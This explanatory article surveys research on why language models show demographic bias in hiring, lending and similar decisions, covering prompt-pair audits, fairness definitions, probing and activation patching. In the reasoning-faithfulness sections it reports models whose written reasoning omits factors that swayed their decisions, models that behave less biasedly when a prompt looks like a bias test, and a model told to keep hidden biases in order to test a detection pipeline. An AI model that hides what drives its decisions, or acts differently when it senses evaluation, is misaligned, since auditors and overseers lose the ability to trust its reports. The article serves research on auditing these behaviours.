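# Why language models produce biased output on some prompts and not others: the evidence from interpretability

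## What a biased output is and what an explanation has to account for

Companies have begun to use large language models, which are neural networks that continue text, in products that screen job applicants. If a model recommends one applicant for interview and rejects another whose application differs only in the name, researchers call the output biased. The bias often varies with the prompt. The same model can treat two groups alike under one description of the task and unequally under another. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, can look for the reason by reading and altering the numbers a model computes between prompt and answer.

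### Prompt pairs and the outcome gap

The basic method comes from labour economics, where researchers send employers matched fictitious applications under different names. With a language model, researchers instead use a prompt pair, which is two prompts that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, write the two prompts as T(C, a) and T(C, a′), where a template T combines the shared context C with an expression of one group or the other. The context is everything except the group signal, including the task, the employer's details and the answer format.

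For a context c, the outcome gap is

gap(c) = rate of favourable answers for group A in c − rate of favourable answers for group B in c

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) computed this gap for fourteen models, using 24,024 prompt pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of them, advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. It gave both applicants the same answer in the other 94% of pairs, which don't affect the difference, so the gap is 510 out of 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was −3.01 points, in favour of Black-named applicants.

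Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model recommends 62% of group A and 61% of group B in context c1, and 62% of A and 52% of B in context c2. The gap is one point in c1 and ten points in c2. Explaining why there is a gap at all may not explain why it is larger in c2. A stereotype learned from the training text might explain why a gap exists, but the model and everything it learned are the same in both contexts. An explanation of the nine-point difference has to identify what in c2 causes the learned association to produce more rejections.

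*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found minimal racial and gender gaps in a plain hiring task whose prompt warned against bias. When the prompt kept the warning but added either a company's name, location and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared in favour of Black and female candidates. Bias can also depend on the kind of answer requested. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on matched résumés. Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, but the lists of recommended jobs tilted only slightly.

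Some apparent gaps between groups can be explained without reference to the groups. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer to 14.1%. These figures count changes in either direction, so they can be high even when the outcome gap is zero, but they show how much a model's answers change under any edit. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) instead estimates a noise floor from repeated runs. For severity ratings, only gemma3 shifted by more than its noise floor, and when names signalled the group, almost all of the shift came from comparisons with one reference name, Greg Baker. A difference between two gaps is noisier than either gap alone. In the invented example,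 suppose there are 100 prompt pairs per context, and the two prompts in a pair get different decisions in 5% of pairs in c1 and 14% in c2. The nine-point difference between the gaps would then have a standard error of about four points.

### Equal treatment, equal rates and recognition

A gap of zero satisfies one of several notions of fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to an individual if it would be the same in a counterfactual world where that person belonged to a different group. A prompt pair is an easy way to approximate this. It changes the name and keeps the rest of the résumé the same, although in the counterfactual world the person's schooling and job history might also have been different.

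Demographic parity instead requires equal rates of favourable decisions among the people in each group who actually apply. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) compares the two definitions and notes formal results showing that some fairness definitions cannot be satisfied together. Suppose a model accepts exactly those applicants who hold a licence, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B hold one. Both prompts in every pair get the same answer, but the groups' acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points, which violates demographic parity.

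Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, measured both on real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They first compared selection rates, as New York City's audit law requires. The ratio of selection rates leaned towards minority applicants at one rating cutoff, towards White applicants at another and towards neither at a third, with wide uncertainty. It also could not separate the model's behaviour from differences between the applicants. To separate them, the researchers changed names and pronouns within the same applications, and models generally gave moderately higher ratings to the female and minority versions. Removing names and pronouns hardly changed the ratios of selection rates, and models could still infer race and gender from the remaining text.

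Equal treatment is also the wrong target for some prompts. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too narrowly on ignoring group membership, and *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) presents equal treatment and recognizing relevant differences as complementary. Demir and colleagues accordingly label each of their prompt pairs by whether the group information affects the correct answer. For two mortgage applications with identical finances, it clearly should not.

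A model can recognise a group without treating it differently. When Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state the race and gender of the altered applicants, the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. This result doesn't show whether the models treated the groups differently. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction between intrinsic bias, which is in a model's internal representations, and extrinsic bias, which appears in its performance on a task.

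A model can represent differences between demographic groups internally while those differences have little effect on its output. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied a model imitating survey respondents. The model's internal arrangement of demographic groups partly matched how those groups differ in real polls, with correlations of up to 0.63. Yet replacing the respondent's entire identity in the prompt changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. This insensitivity is a defect in a simulated survey but would be welcome in a hiring tool.

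### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write what a layer does to a list x, leaving out a rescaling step, as

new x = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

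Each layer adds to what is already there, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then adds a transformed copy of the relevant contents to the current token's sum. This lets information about a name near the top of a résumé reach the last word of the prompt. The MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on one token at a time. Researchers often describe it as a memory that detects a pattern in the sum and writes associated information back. Mistral-7B, the model in Robbani's study, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in total. Because the heads and MLP blocks all add to the sum, researchers can ask how much each contributed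 to an answer.

At the last token, the model converts the sum into logits, one score for each token it could produce next. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, had a model decide mortgage applications by limiting its output to two tokens, A for approve and B for deny. The token with the higher logit is the decision, and the difference between the two logits is the margin, which can shift without changing the decision.

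Many properties appear to correspond to directions, which are lines in the space of a model's activations along which the property varies. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) used the usual method to find a direction for user expertise. They averaged a model's activations over sentences in which the user sounds expert, did the same for sentences in which the user sounds like a novice, and subtracted one average from the other. Projecting any other activation onto the resulting line gives a score for how expert the model represents the user to be. Karvonen and Marks find directions for race and gender the same way.

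Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers that determine what every head and MLP block does. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text and picks up the associations in that text. Alignment training then teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Commonly, a second network, the reward model, scores the model's responses, and training adjusts the weights towards responses that score well. Tripathy and Buckmann found that the version of their mortgage model that had only been pretrained approved everyone regardless of credit risk, so it had no gap, but only because it was making no real decisions. Alignment training does not automatically produce equal treatment either. The common algorithm that Demir and colleagues examine compares responses to the same prompt but never compares the two sides of a prompt pair, and the reward model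 they tested scored identical responses higher under White and male prompts.

The weights are fixed after training, so they are the same in c1 and c2. The nine-point difference must come from how the words in each context change the activations.

### Three candidate explanations

One possibility is that something in c2 leads the model to represent the race or gender that the name suggests, while in c1 it processes the name without representing either. If so, a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations, should be able to identify the group in c2 but not in c1.

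Recognising the group could also reduce bias in a model's output. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) examines prompts in which "black" and "white" might mean colours or races. Readouts of the internal states mentioned race 74.4% less often in the aligned model than in the base model. The paper suggests that when a model fails to represent race, it does not trigger its safeguards and so gives more biased answers.

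Alternatively, the model may represent the group in both contexts but use it only in c2. For example, a description of company culture might lead some component to use the name when judging fit, while nothing in c1 does. A probe would then detect the group equally well in both contexts. Patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another, would reveal the difference. Patching in the group information from the other prompt in the pair should shift the margin in c2 and leave it unchanged in c1 at every layer.

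The remaining candidate is suppression, in which the group affects the computation in both contexts, but in c1 later components cancel the effect before it reaches the output. If so, researchers should find a difference in the margin partway through the model's layers in c1 that disappears by the last layer, and disabling the cancelling components should bring the gap back.

Behaviour alone can suggest that a model is suppressing a stereotype. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that aligned models hold back stereotypes when a prompt is built like a bias test. On sentence completion, which looks less like a test, they still scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is unbiased. But a model that never retrieved the stereotype in the test-like prompts would produce the same scores.

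Use and suppression are the hardest pair to tell apart, as the mortgage study shows. The model approved 27.27% of White-named applicants and 27.13% of Black-named ones, and its decisions differed on only 22 of 1,500 pairs. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through the layers to a size of about 1,200, before dropping to about 8 in the last. When Tripathy and Buckmann added 40 times this difference to the activations of 32 approved White-named applicants, nearly all the approvals became denials in some middle layers. They interpret this as suppression. But a change that large could alter a decision that the natural difference does not affect, so the model may still represent race without using it. Finding the components that cancel the difference and switching them off would provide much better evidence.

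The two gaps might also differ because more applicants are close to the borderline in c2, even if the group shifts the margin by the same amount in both contexts. In a test by Yang and colleagues, changing a biography from male to female lowered the score for "professor" against "nurse" by about half a unit, while scores varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20. If scores follow a bell curve centred on the borderline, a shift of that size changes about one answer in a hundred. With a standard deviation of 1, it would change about nineteen in a hundred. Comparing margins as well as decisions reveals this effect. These explanations can also combine. For example, four of the nine points might come from registration and five from use.

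### Correlation and intervention

If a probe can predict the group from a model's activations, those activations correlate with the group signal. This is weak evidence about what causes a gap in the output, since later components may not use that information. The probe may also be detecting something else about the names, which differ in length, rarity and what they suggest about income. If researchers change the activation while holding the prompt fixed and the answer changes, they have at least shown that the output depends on what they changed.

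Fuentes and Mueller have both correlational and causal evidence. The correlational evidence is that their expertise score changed with a user's stated race or gender, even where the reading level of the model's replies mostly did not. The causal evidence is that pushing activations along the expertise direction changed both reading level and hiring rates. This shows that the direction affects the output, but not that the much smaller shift caused by a demographic label is enough to change a decision.

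Interventions can change more than they are meant to. Yang and colleagues call swapping a name in a prompt a compound treatment, because it alters the wording along with the group. Edits to activations can have the same problem. Tripathy and Buckmann checked for this by repeating their experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The activation differences were much smaller and flipped far fewer approvals. This counts against the idea that any two names would work as well, although a smaller difference also produces a smaller edit at the same multiplier.

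## Experiments that vary the prompt, and the reasons models give

Researchers can look for the part of a prompt that leads to biased output by changing one thing at a time and counting the answers. This requires only the ability to send prompts, so it works on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot read. Such experiments cannot locate a cause inside the model, but they establish which differences in behaviour a proposed cause would have to explain. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text might explain the bias without an examination of the model's internals.

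### Asking openly and asking indirectly

A model that rejects a stereotype when asked about it may still follow it in a task that doesn't mention it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, using two tasks adapted from psychology. In the word association test, the prompt gives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words, some about home and some about careers. The model writes one of the names after each word. The score is the share of Julia's words that concern home, plus the share of Ben's words that concern careers, minus 1. It is 0 if the model ignores gender and 1 if it follows the stereotype every time. If the model gives each name eight words, and six of the eight fit the stereotype in each case, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5.

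The other task is a relative decision test, in which the model chooses between two people. Psychologists have found that direct comparisons reveal implicit bias better than separate ratings do. Bai and colleagues tested eight aligned models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found pervasive stereotyping, although the models had looked unbiased on standard benchmarks.

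Besides being indirect, the association test has no neutral option, whereas an open question usually lets the model decline to favour anyone. The names also come with no other information, so a very slight preference can decide the answer for every word. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the stereotype affects the logits more than it does when someone asks openly.

In an earlier study, *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) varied the dialect of the prompt without mentioning race. They gave models texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked what the speaker was like. The models, the newest of which was GPT-4, linked African American English to adjectives more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that psychologists had recorded from human participants. When the prompt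 named Black people openly, the models' associations were much more positive, and alignment training had widened this gap. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of Standard American English speakers. In a murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the former and 22.8% of the latter.

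Dialect is a less specific signal than a stated race, since it can also suggest region, class or informality. But a gap of this kind is still a problem for any explanation based on how a model represents the word "Black", because the model's internal response to dialect may be quite different.

### Gaps that cancel in the average

*Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and then screen them. The prompts described the job seeker as a woman, as a man, or without specifying gender, a basic design that Elass (2024) had registered in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the average gap in screening scores was close to zero.

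Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that six models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2, scored male and female candidates differently depending on the share of women in the occupation. In occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, female candidates scored about 2.7% lower than male ones. Where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, female candidates scored higher by about the same amount. In the most male-dominated occupations, women were also 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass a simulated first screening. A small difference in scores can have this effect because a cutoff rejects even candidates who fall just short.

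The overall gap is a weighted sum of the gaps in each context:

average gap = Σ share(c) × gap(c)

where share(c) is the fraction of prompts that have context c. If half the prompts have a gap of −2.7 and the other half a gap of +2.7, the average is zero and a pooled audit finds nothing to explain.

Pooling can mislead an interpretability study in the same way. Suppose that a model component raises women's scores for nursing jobs and lowers them for mechanics' jobs. Ablating it might leave the average gap over all jobs unchanged, and a researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the component is unrelated to gender bias. To find it, the researcher has to measure its effect separately for each occupation. An explanation of the Bocconi data has to account for this kind of interaction, in which the same information about gender raises the score in one context and lowers it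 in another.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School attributes the contradictions between earlier studies to this cancellation. It probably explains some of the disagreement, but the Bocconi team's own results have also changed over time. In a December 2024 seminar abstract, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues reported that models discriminated against women, most of all in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. The change might be due to newer models or a different set of occupations.

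Gaps can also cancel out when groups are combined. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés in which leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Comparing all Black applicants with all White applicants could hide much of this pattern.

Gender affected the Bocconi scores in two ways. In résumés for women, the models wrote more about friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a classifier could tell with 81% accuracy whether a model had written a résumé for a man or a woman. The models also scored an identical résumé differently when only the stated gender changed. Only this last comparison uses a prompt pair, because the résumés the models wrote for women and men differ in context as well as in the group signal.

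More detail about education and experience made the written résumés less stereotyped but did not remove the bias in scoring. Asking for gender neutrality changed almost nothing, according to Antipov, while an instruction to favour women raised their scores far too much, by more than 20% according to SMC España. So the models can change how they treat gender when an instruction tells them which gender to favour. A request for neutrality may have had little effect because it gives no such direction, and to follow it the model would have to detect an influence on its own scoring. The scores alone cannot confirm this explanation.

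The direction of a gap depends on the question as well. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. In the Bocconi study, the models also recommended lower pay for women when the prompt stated gender. The gap averaged 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, and reached about $186 in the occupations where men's and women's real pay differs most.

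When the researchers signalled gender through names instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 tended to recommend more. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) found that both signals favoured men. Stating that the candidate was male raised the recommended salary by $2,408, and in 80,000 further queries that used only names, all four models recommended more for men. A name and a stated gender can evidently have the same effect in one model and opposite effects in another, so an explanation established with one kind of signal needs a separate test with the other.

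Bommasani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with averages in records from deployed systems. Their data on 4 million real job applications showed disparities at particular positions that did not appear in the pooled data. The tools they studied were not language models, and outcome data could not have identified an internal cause. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* investigation tested two commercial recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

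### Bias from feedback and from sampling

Models can also acquire a stereotype during a task. Sky TG24's *Quando l'AI discrimina nei colloqui di lavoro* (2026) describes a simulated hiring game devised by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago. Models placed candidates from invented ethnic groups in jobs and learned from the results. They came to sort the groups into different kinds of work, and did worse than human players. Because the groups were invented, the training text cannot have contained stereotypes about them.

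Such sorting can arise even if the groups are equally able. Suppose every candidate succeeds at every job nine times out of ten, and the model repeats whatever has worked. If it happens to pick someone from group A as its first doctor and the doctor does well, it picks from group A again. Most of these picks also succeed, so the model keeps choosing group A and never learns that group B would have done just as well.

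Two prompts that describe the same candidates and jobs could then produce opposite preferences because their early rounds went differently. A search of the weights would not find a stored link between the group and the occupation, so the explanation would have to trace how the model uses the record of earlier rounds to make its next decision.

The amount of bias can vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which start with a window of masked positions and fill it in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. The user sets how many tokens the model fills in at each step, the rule for choosing which positions to fill, and how large a block of text the model works on at once. Saito and colleagues tried 24 combinations of these settings on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream.

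Their questions came from Open-BBQ, a version of the bias benchmark BBQ. Each question concerns two people from different groups. In half the cases the text does not contain enough information to choose between them, and the right answer is neither. For those ambiguous cases the bias score is

(stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers

All three models favoured stereotyped answers on ambiguous questions and showed little bias when the text made the answer clear. Each model's bias score changed by more than 40% between settings, and the models' ranking by bias often changed too. Some of the variation arose because the models failed more often to answer in the required format when they filled in more tokens per step. Dream failed so often at the fastest settings that its scores there are unreliable. For the two LLaDA models, the rule for choosing which positions to fill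 also had a large effect.

Further training on bias-reduction data lowered the average bias score but left most of the variation. After ordinary fine-tuning, LLaDA ranked from first to third among the three models, depending on the settings. Additional penalties for treating group words unequally reduced both the average score and the variation in LLaDA, but not consistently in the other models. Saito and colleagues note that bias scores for ordinary language models also vary with sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen.

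In the invented example of c1 and c2, then, the nine-point difference would need an internal explanation only if both used the same sampling settings. Comparing logits before sampling avoids this problem for a one-token answer, but not when the model writes several sentences first, because each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next. With diffusion models, the written order can also mislead, because a model that fills positions in random order within a large block may fill in its answer before it finishes the reasoning printed above it.

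### Factors the reasoning leaves out

An ordinary model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the reasoning can influence the decision. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave early evidence that this reasoning doesn't list everything that influenced the decision, so an auditor may not find the cause of a gap by reading it. In one experiment, the correct option was (A) for every example question in the prompt. This made the models more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and their reasoning supported whichever answer they gave. Of 426 explanations supporting answers that followed a planted cue, only one mentioned the cue. The models also justified stereotyped answers to questions about social groups without citing the stereotype.

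Turpin and colleagues had to decide in advance which influence to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences and applied it to seven models making yes-or-no decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions.

1. A program groups the inputs, such as loan applications, into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each.
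2. A language model reads these 30 inputs, without seeing the tested model's answers, and proposes concepts that might sway a decision. Religion is one example and formal writing another.
3. For each concept, a language model edits the inputs to produce two versions, one with the concept added or made more prominent and one with it removed. A judge model discards concepts whose two versions differ in other ways. This removed 42% of the candidates.
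4. The tested model answers the original inputs. If its reasoning cites a concept as grounds for the decision in more than 30% of responses, the pipeline drops that concept, because the model already discloses it.
5. The tested model decides on both versions of 20 inputs per cluster, and the number doubles at each later stage. Among the pairs where the two decisions differ, the pipeline again drops any concept that the reasoning cites more than 30% of the time.
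6. A statistical test checks whether the decisions flip more often in one direction than in the other. Testing stops early for a concept with very strong evidence or with almost no chance of reaching significance.

The last step uses McNemar's test. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the concept, and c the number in which it accepts only the version without it. The test statistic is approximately (b − c)² / (b + c), and the outcome gap is (b − c) / n, where n is the total number of pairs. To limit false discoveries from testing many concepts, the pipeline divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of concepts tested.

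Adding a sentence that gave the applicant a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. In the pairs where its decisions differed, it cited religion in 12.4% of responses.

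The 12.4% is weaker evidence of unmentioned influence than it appears. The size of the gap and the reported p-value together imply about 355 flipped decisions, roughly 224 in favour of the minority religion and 131 against. If the 131 had unrelated causes, such as random sampling, and as many unrelated flips went the other way, then religion was decisive in only about 93 of the 355 flips, or 26%. A model that cited religion exactly when it was decisive would therefore cite it in 26% of the flipped pairs, which is still under the 30% threshold. Claude's 12.4% is lower, so some influence probably did go unmentioned. But when effects are small and the model is noisy, the threshold alone cannot distinguish a model that reports its reasons from one that omits them.

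In the hiring task, the pipeline found effects that did not appear in the models' reasoning. Gender had such an effect in five of the seven models, always favouring women, and Black-sounding names did in five, always favouring Black candidates. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 points. Karvonen and Marks had found larger gaps on the same résumés, and race never appeared in the reasoning of their models either. The size of the effect again depended on the signal. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for women ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points, depending on whether the edit swapped pronouns, changed a first name or added a word such as "male". The pipeline also found factors that no one had listed beforehand. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a job that did not require Spanish, and both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in formal English.

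These results are hard to reconcile with the Bocconi study. The hiring task used a single job description, for software engineering, where most workers are men, so any gap should favour men if the Bocconi pattern held. The two studies used different models, and one asked for a score and the other for a decision with reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the occupation. It will remain unclear which difference matters until someone runs both designs on the same models.

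In *Auditing large language models for race & gender*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also found bias in this direction. They suspect that training meant to correct bias is responsible, but say the cause is unclear. Comparing a model's answers to different prompts cannot identify the cause, because a preference from pretraining and one from later training could produce the same decisions.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their pipeline by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain concepts without saying so. The pipeline detected 85% of these hidden biases and always got their direction right. When the researchers instructed Gemma to state the bias openly, the pipeline correctly excluded every case. The model that judged whether the reasoning cited a concept agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. It mostly erred by counting a concept as cited when the annotators did not, so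 the pipeline probably misses some unmentioned biases.

The pipeline found no unmentioned biases in Grok 4.1 Fast's admissions decisions, but this does not mean group membership had no effect on them. Grok mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, it counted an applicant's background as a point in favour. In loan decisions, it noted the background and called it irrelevant, but the pipeline treats such a disclaimer as disclosure and drops the concept.

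### Whether biased reasoning goes with biased answers

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for reasoning that omits a factor, but reasoning can also be openly stereotyped. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased answers come with biased reasoning. They gave BBQ questions about eleven kinds of bias to five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased, and the researchers correlated these labels with whether the answer was biased.

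The correlations were mostly positive but always below 0.6. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status they ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56 in every model. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that models that make biased decisions do not always produce biased reasoning.

The measurements are too rough to support much more than that. The study counted every wrong answer as biased, including answers that went against the stereotype and ordinary failures of reading comprehension. Such errors lower the correlation but aren't evidence of hidden prejudice. Llama's labels may also contain mistakes. And two yes-or-no labels can correlate strongly only if "yes" is about equally common in both. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 10% of the reasoning and 30% of the answers are biased. Even if biased reasoning always leads to a biased answer, the correlation is only 0.51.

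Another of their experiments provides stronger evidence because it changes the reasoning directly. When the researchers inserted unbiased reasoning that the model had written itself, its answers generally became more accurate, which they interpret as a reduction in bias. Biased reasoning had the opposite effect, and unbiased reasoning from a different model helped less than the model's own. So the text of the reasoning affects the answer, at least when someone supplies it. When the models reasoned step by step in the usual way, some became fairer and others less fair.

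### What an unmentioned factor proves

If a model's reasoning never mentions race, that alone is little evidence about whether race affected the decision, because a model that ignores race would not be expected to mention it. The omission is informative when prompt pairs also show an outcome gap. Race or something else in the signal is then changing some decisions, and the reasoning is an incomplete account of them. This finding applies to the decisions as a set and doesn't identify which ones were affected. In the Claude example, religion may have been irrelevant to most of the flipped pairs, and the reasoning doesn't show which ones.

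The omission also does not prove that the model is concealing something. It may have reacted to a name that is rare in its training text, without representing the applicant's race as such. It may have represented race and used it without that influence appearing in the text it wrote. Or it may have cited a stand-in for race, such as an activity more common in one group, which the check by Arcuschin and colleagues would not catch. These possibilities need different fixes, but they can all produce the same text. A mention is not conclusive either, since a model that dismisses the applicant's background as irrelevant may or may not have been influenced by it.

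A detail in the prompt can also affect the decision through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions it. In the loan example, the sentence about religion may have changed how the model described the debt, and that description may have determined the decision. Each response would look reasonable on its own, and only someone who read both would see the double standard.

An experiment could test whether bias reaches the decision through the model's written reasoning by swapping the reasoning between the two prompts in a pair without moving the names. If the decision changes with the reasoning, the bias passes through the text, and a monitor that compares many pairs might detect it there. If the decision still follows the name, the bias bypasses the text, and finding it requires access to the model's activations.

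## Probing: can group membership be read from a model's activations?

A gap may appear in only one context because the model represents the applicant's group only there. Researchers can check for this with a probe.

### How a probe works

In an early study, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed the chat model LLaMa2Chat-13B for its user's age, gender, education and social class. Most studies use the same method.

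1. Collect prompts whose group is known. Chen and colleagues had two language models write 13,900 conversations, each with a user of a specified kind, such as an adolescent or a woman.
2. Run each prompt through the model and save the activation at one layer and one position. Chen and colleagues added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or age, and so on) and saved the 5,120 numbers at the last token.
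3. Label each activation with its group and train a linear classifier on most of them, here 80%.
4. Test the classifier on the rest.
5. Repeat for every layer.

The classifier is usually a logistic regression. For an activation x, it computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability that the prompt belongs to group A, w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a constant, which some studies leave out. Training adjusts the weights to give the correct groups the highest possible probabilities, usually with a penalty on large weights. For example, if x = (1, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, then w · x + b = 2 and p is 0.88. The weights also define a direction, since moving x along w raises p.

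At the best layer, the probes identified age with 98% accuracy, gender with 94%, education with 96% and class with 97%. Accuracy was generally higher in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were detecting more than the wording of the conversation.

### Stated groups, stereotyped topics and real users

The wording of the conversations may explain those scores. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same conversations using only short sequences of letters and words, without any language model. It reached 92% to 98% accuracy, and all four of the probes' scores fell within its margin of error. The rise in the probes' scores with depth doesn't rule out this explanation, because the probes read the last token, and attention may need several layers to bring information about the relevant words there. When Garg trained the text classifier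 on conversations written by one of the two models and tested it on the other's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so the classifier had partly learned the writing model's style.

Garg proposes reporting how much of the available room above the text classifier a probe recovers:

recovered share = (probe score − text-only score) / (highest possible score − text-only score)

The highest possible score is 1, so for gender this is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter. Because the denominator is only 0.08, a small error in either score changes the result a lot. The simulated users were supposed to reveal their group, so the data cannot show whether the model represents it beyond what the wording reveals.

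A better test is to train the probe on one kind of cue and apply it to another. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) trained probes on introductions in which users either stated their group or gave no information. In Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, accuracy reached 100% within the first half of the layers. The probes were then applied to conversations in which the user stated no group but mentioned stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Gemma's probe predicted an Asian user in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics and 7.4% of those with neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

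The probes were not trained on these topics, so they must have detected something that the topics share with a stated group. That might be an inference about the user, or only the association between miso soup and Asia. The probes were also less reliable on prompts unlike those they were trained on. As neutral conversations went on, the age probes for Llama and Gemma began to predict that the user was a child.

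Probes do much worse on real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used conversations from people who had reported their own demographics, and tested each probe on people who were not in its training data. They measured macro F1, which accounts for both missed and false identifications and weights every group equally. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the best scores were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included and around 70 with two equally common groups. The probes beat simple baselines mainly in some of the later layers.

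Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, offer a statistical reason for such drops. They measure AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random text from one group a higher score than a random text from the other. In six open models, AUC was close to 1 when every text contained an explicit group marker, and between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text. Suppose that a share α of texts contain a marker and that the probe separates marked texts almost perfectly. It then orders a pair correctly if either text has a marker, and has to guess if neither does, which happens with probability (1 − α)². Half of those guesses are wrong, so their formula reduces to approximately

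AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

If 30% of texts contain markers, this gives a score of 0.755. A low score can therefore mean that most texts contain no markers of the group, even if the model represents the group clearly in the texts that do.

Names and writing style fall between these extremes. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "we", and one with features more common in men's. They also asked for a sign-off with a typically female or male name. In Llama-3.2-3B, probes identified the style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, both at layer 5 of 28. The probes used activations averaged over all tokens, which favours style because style changes many words, while a name takes up only a few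 tokens.

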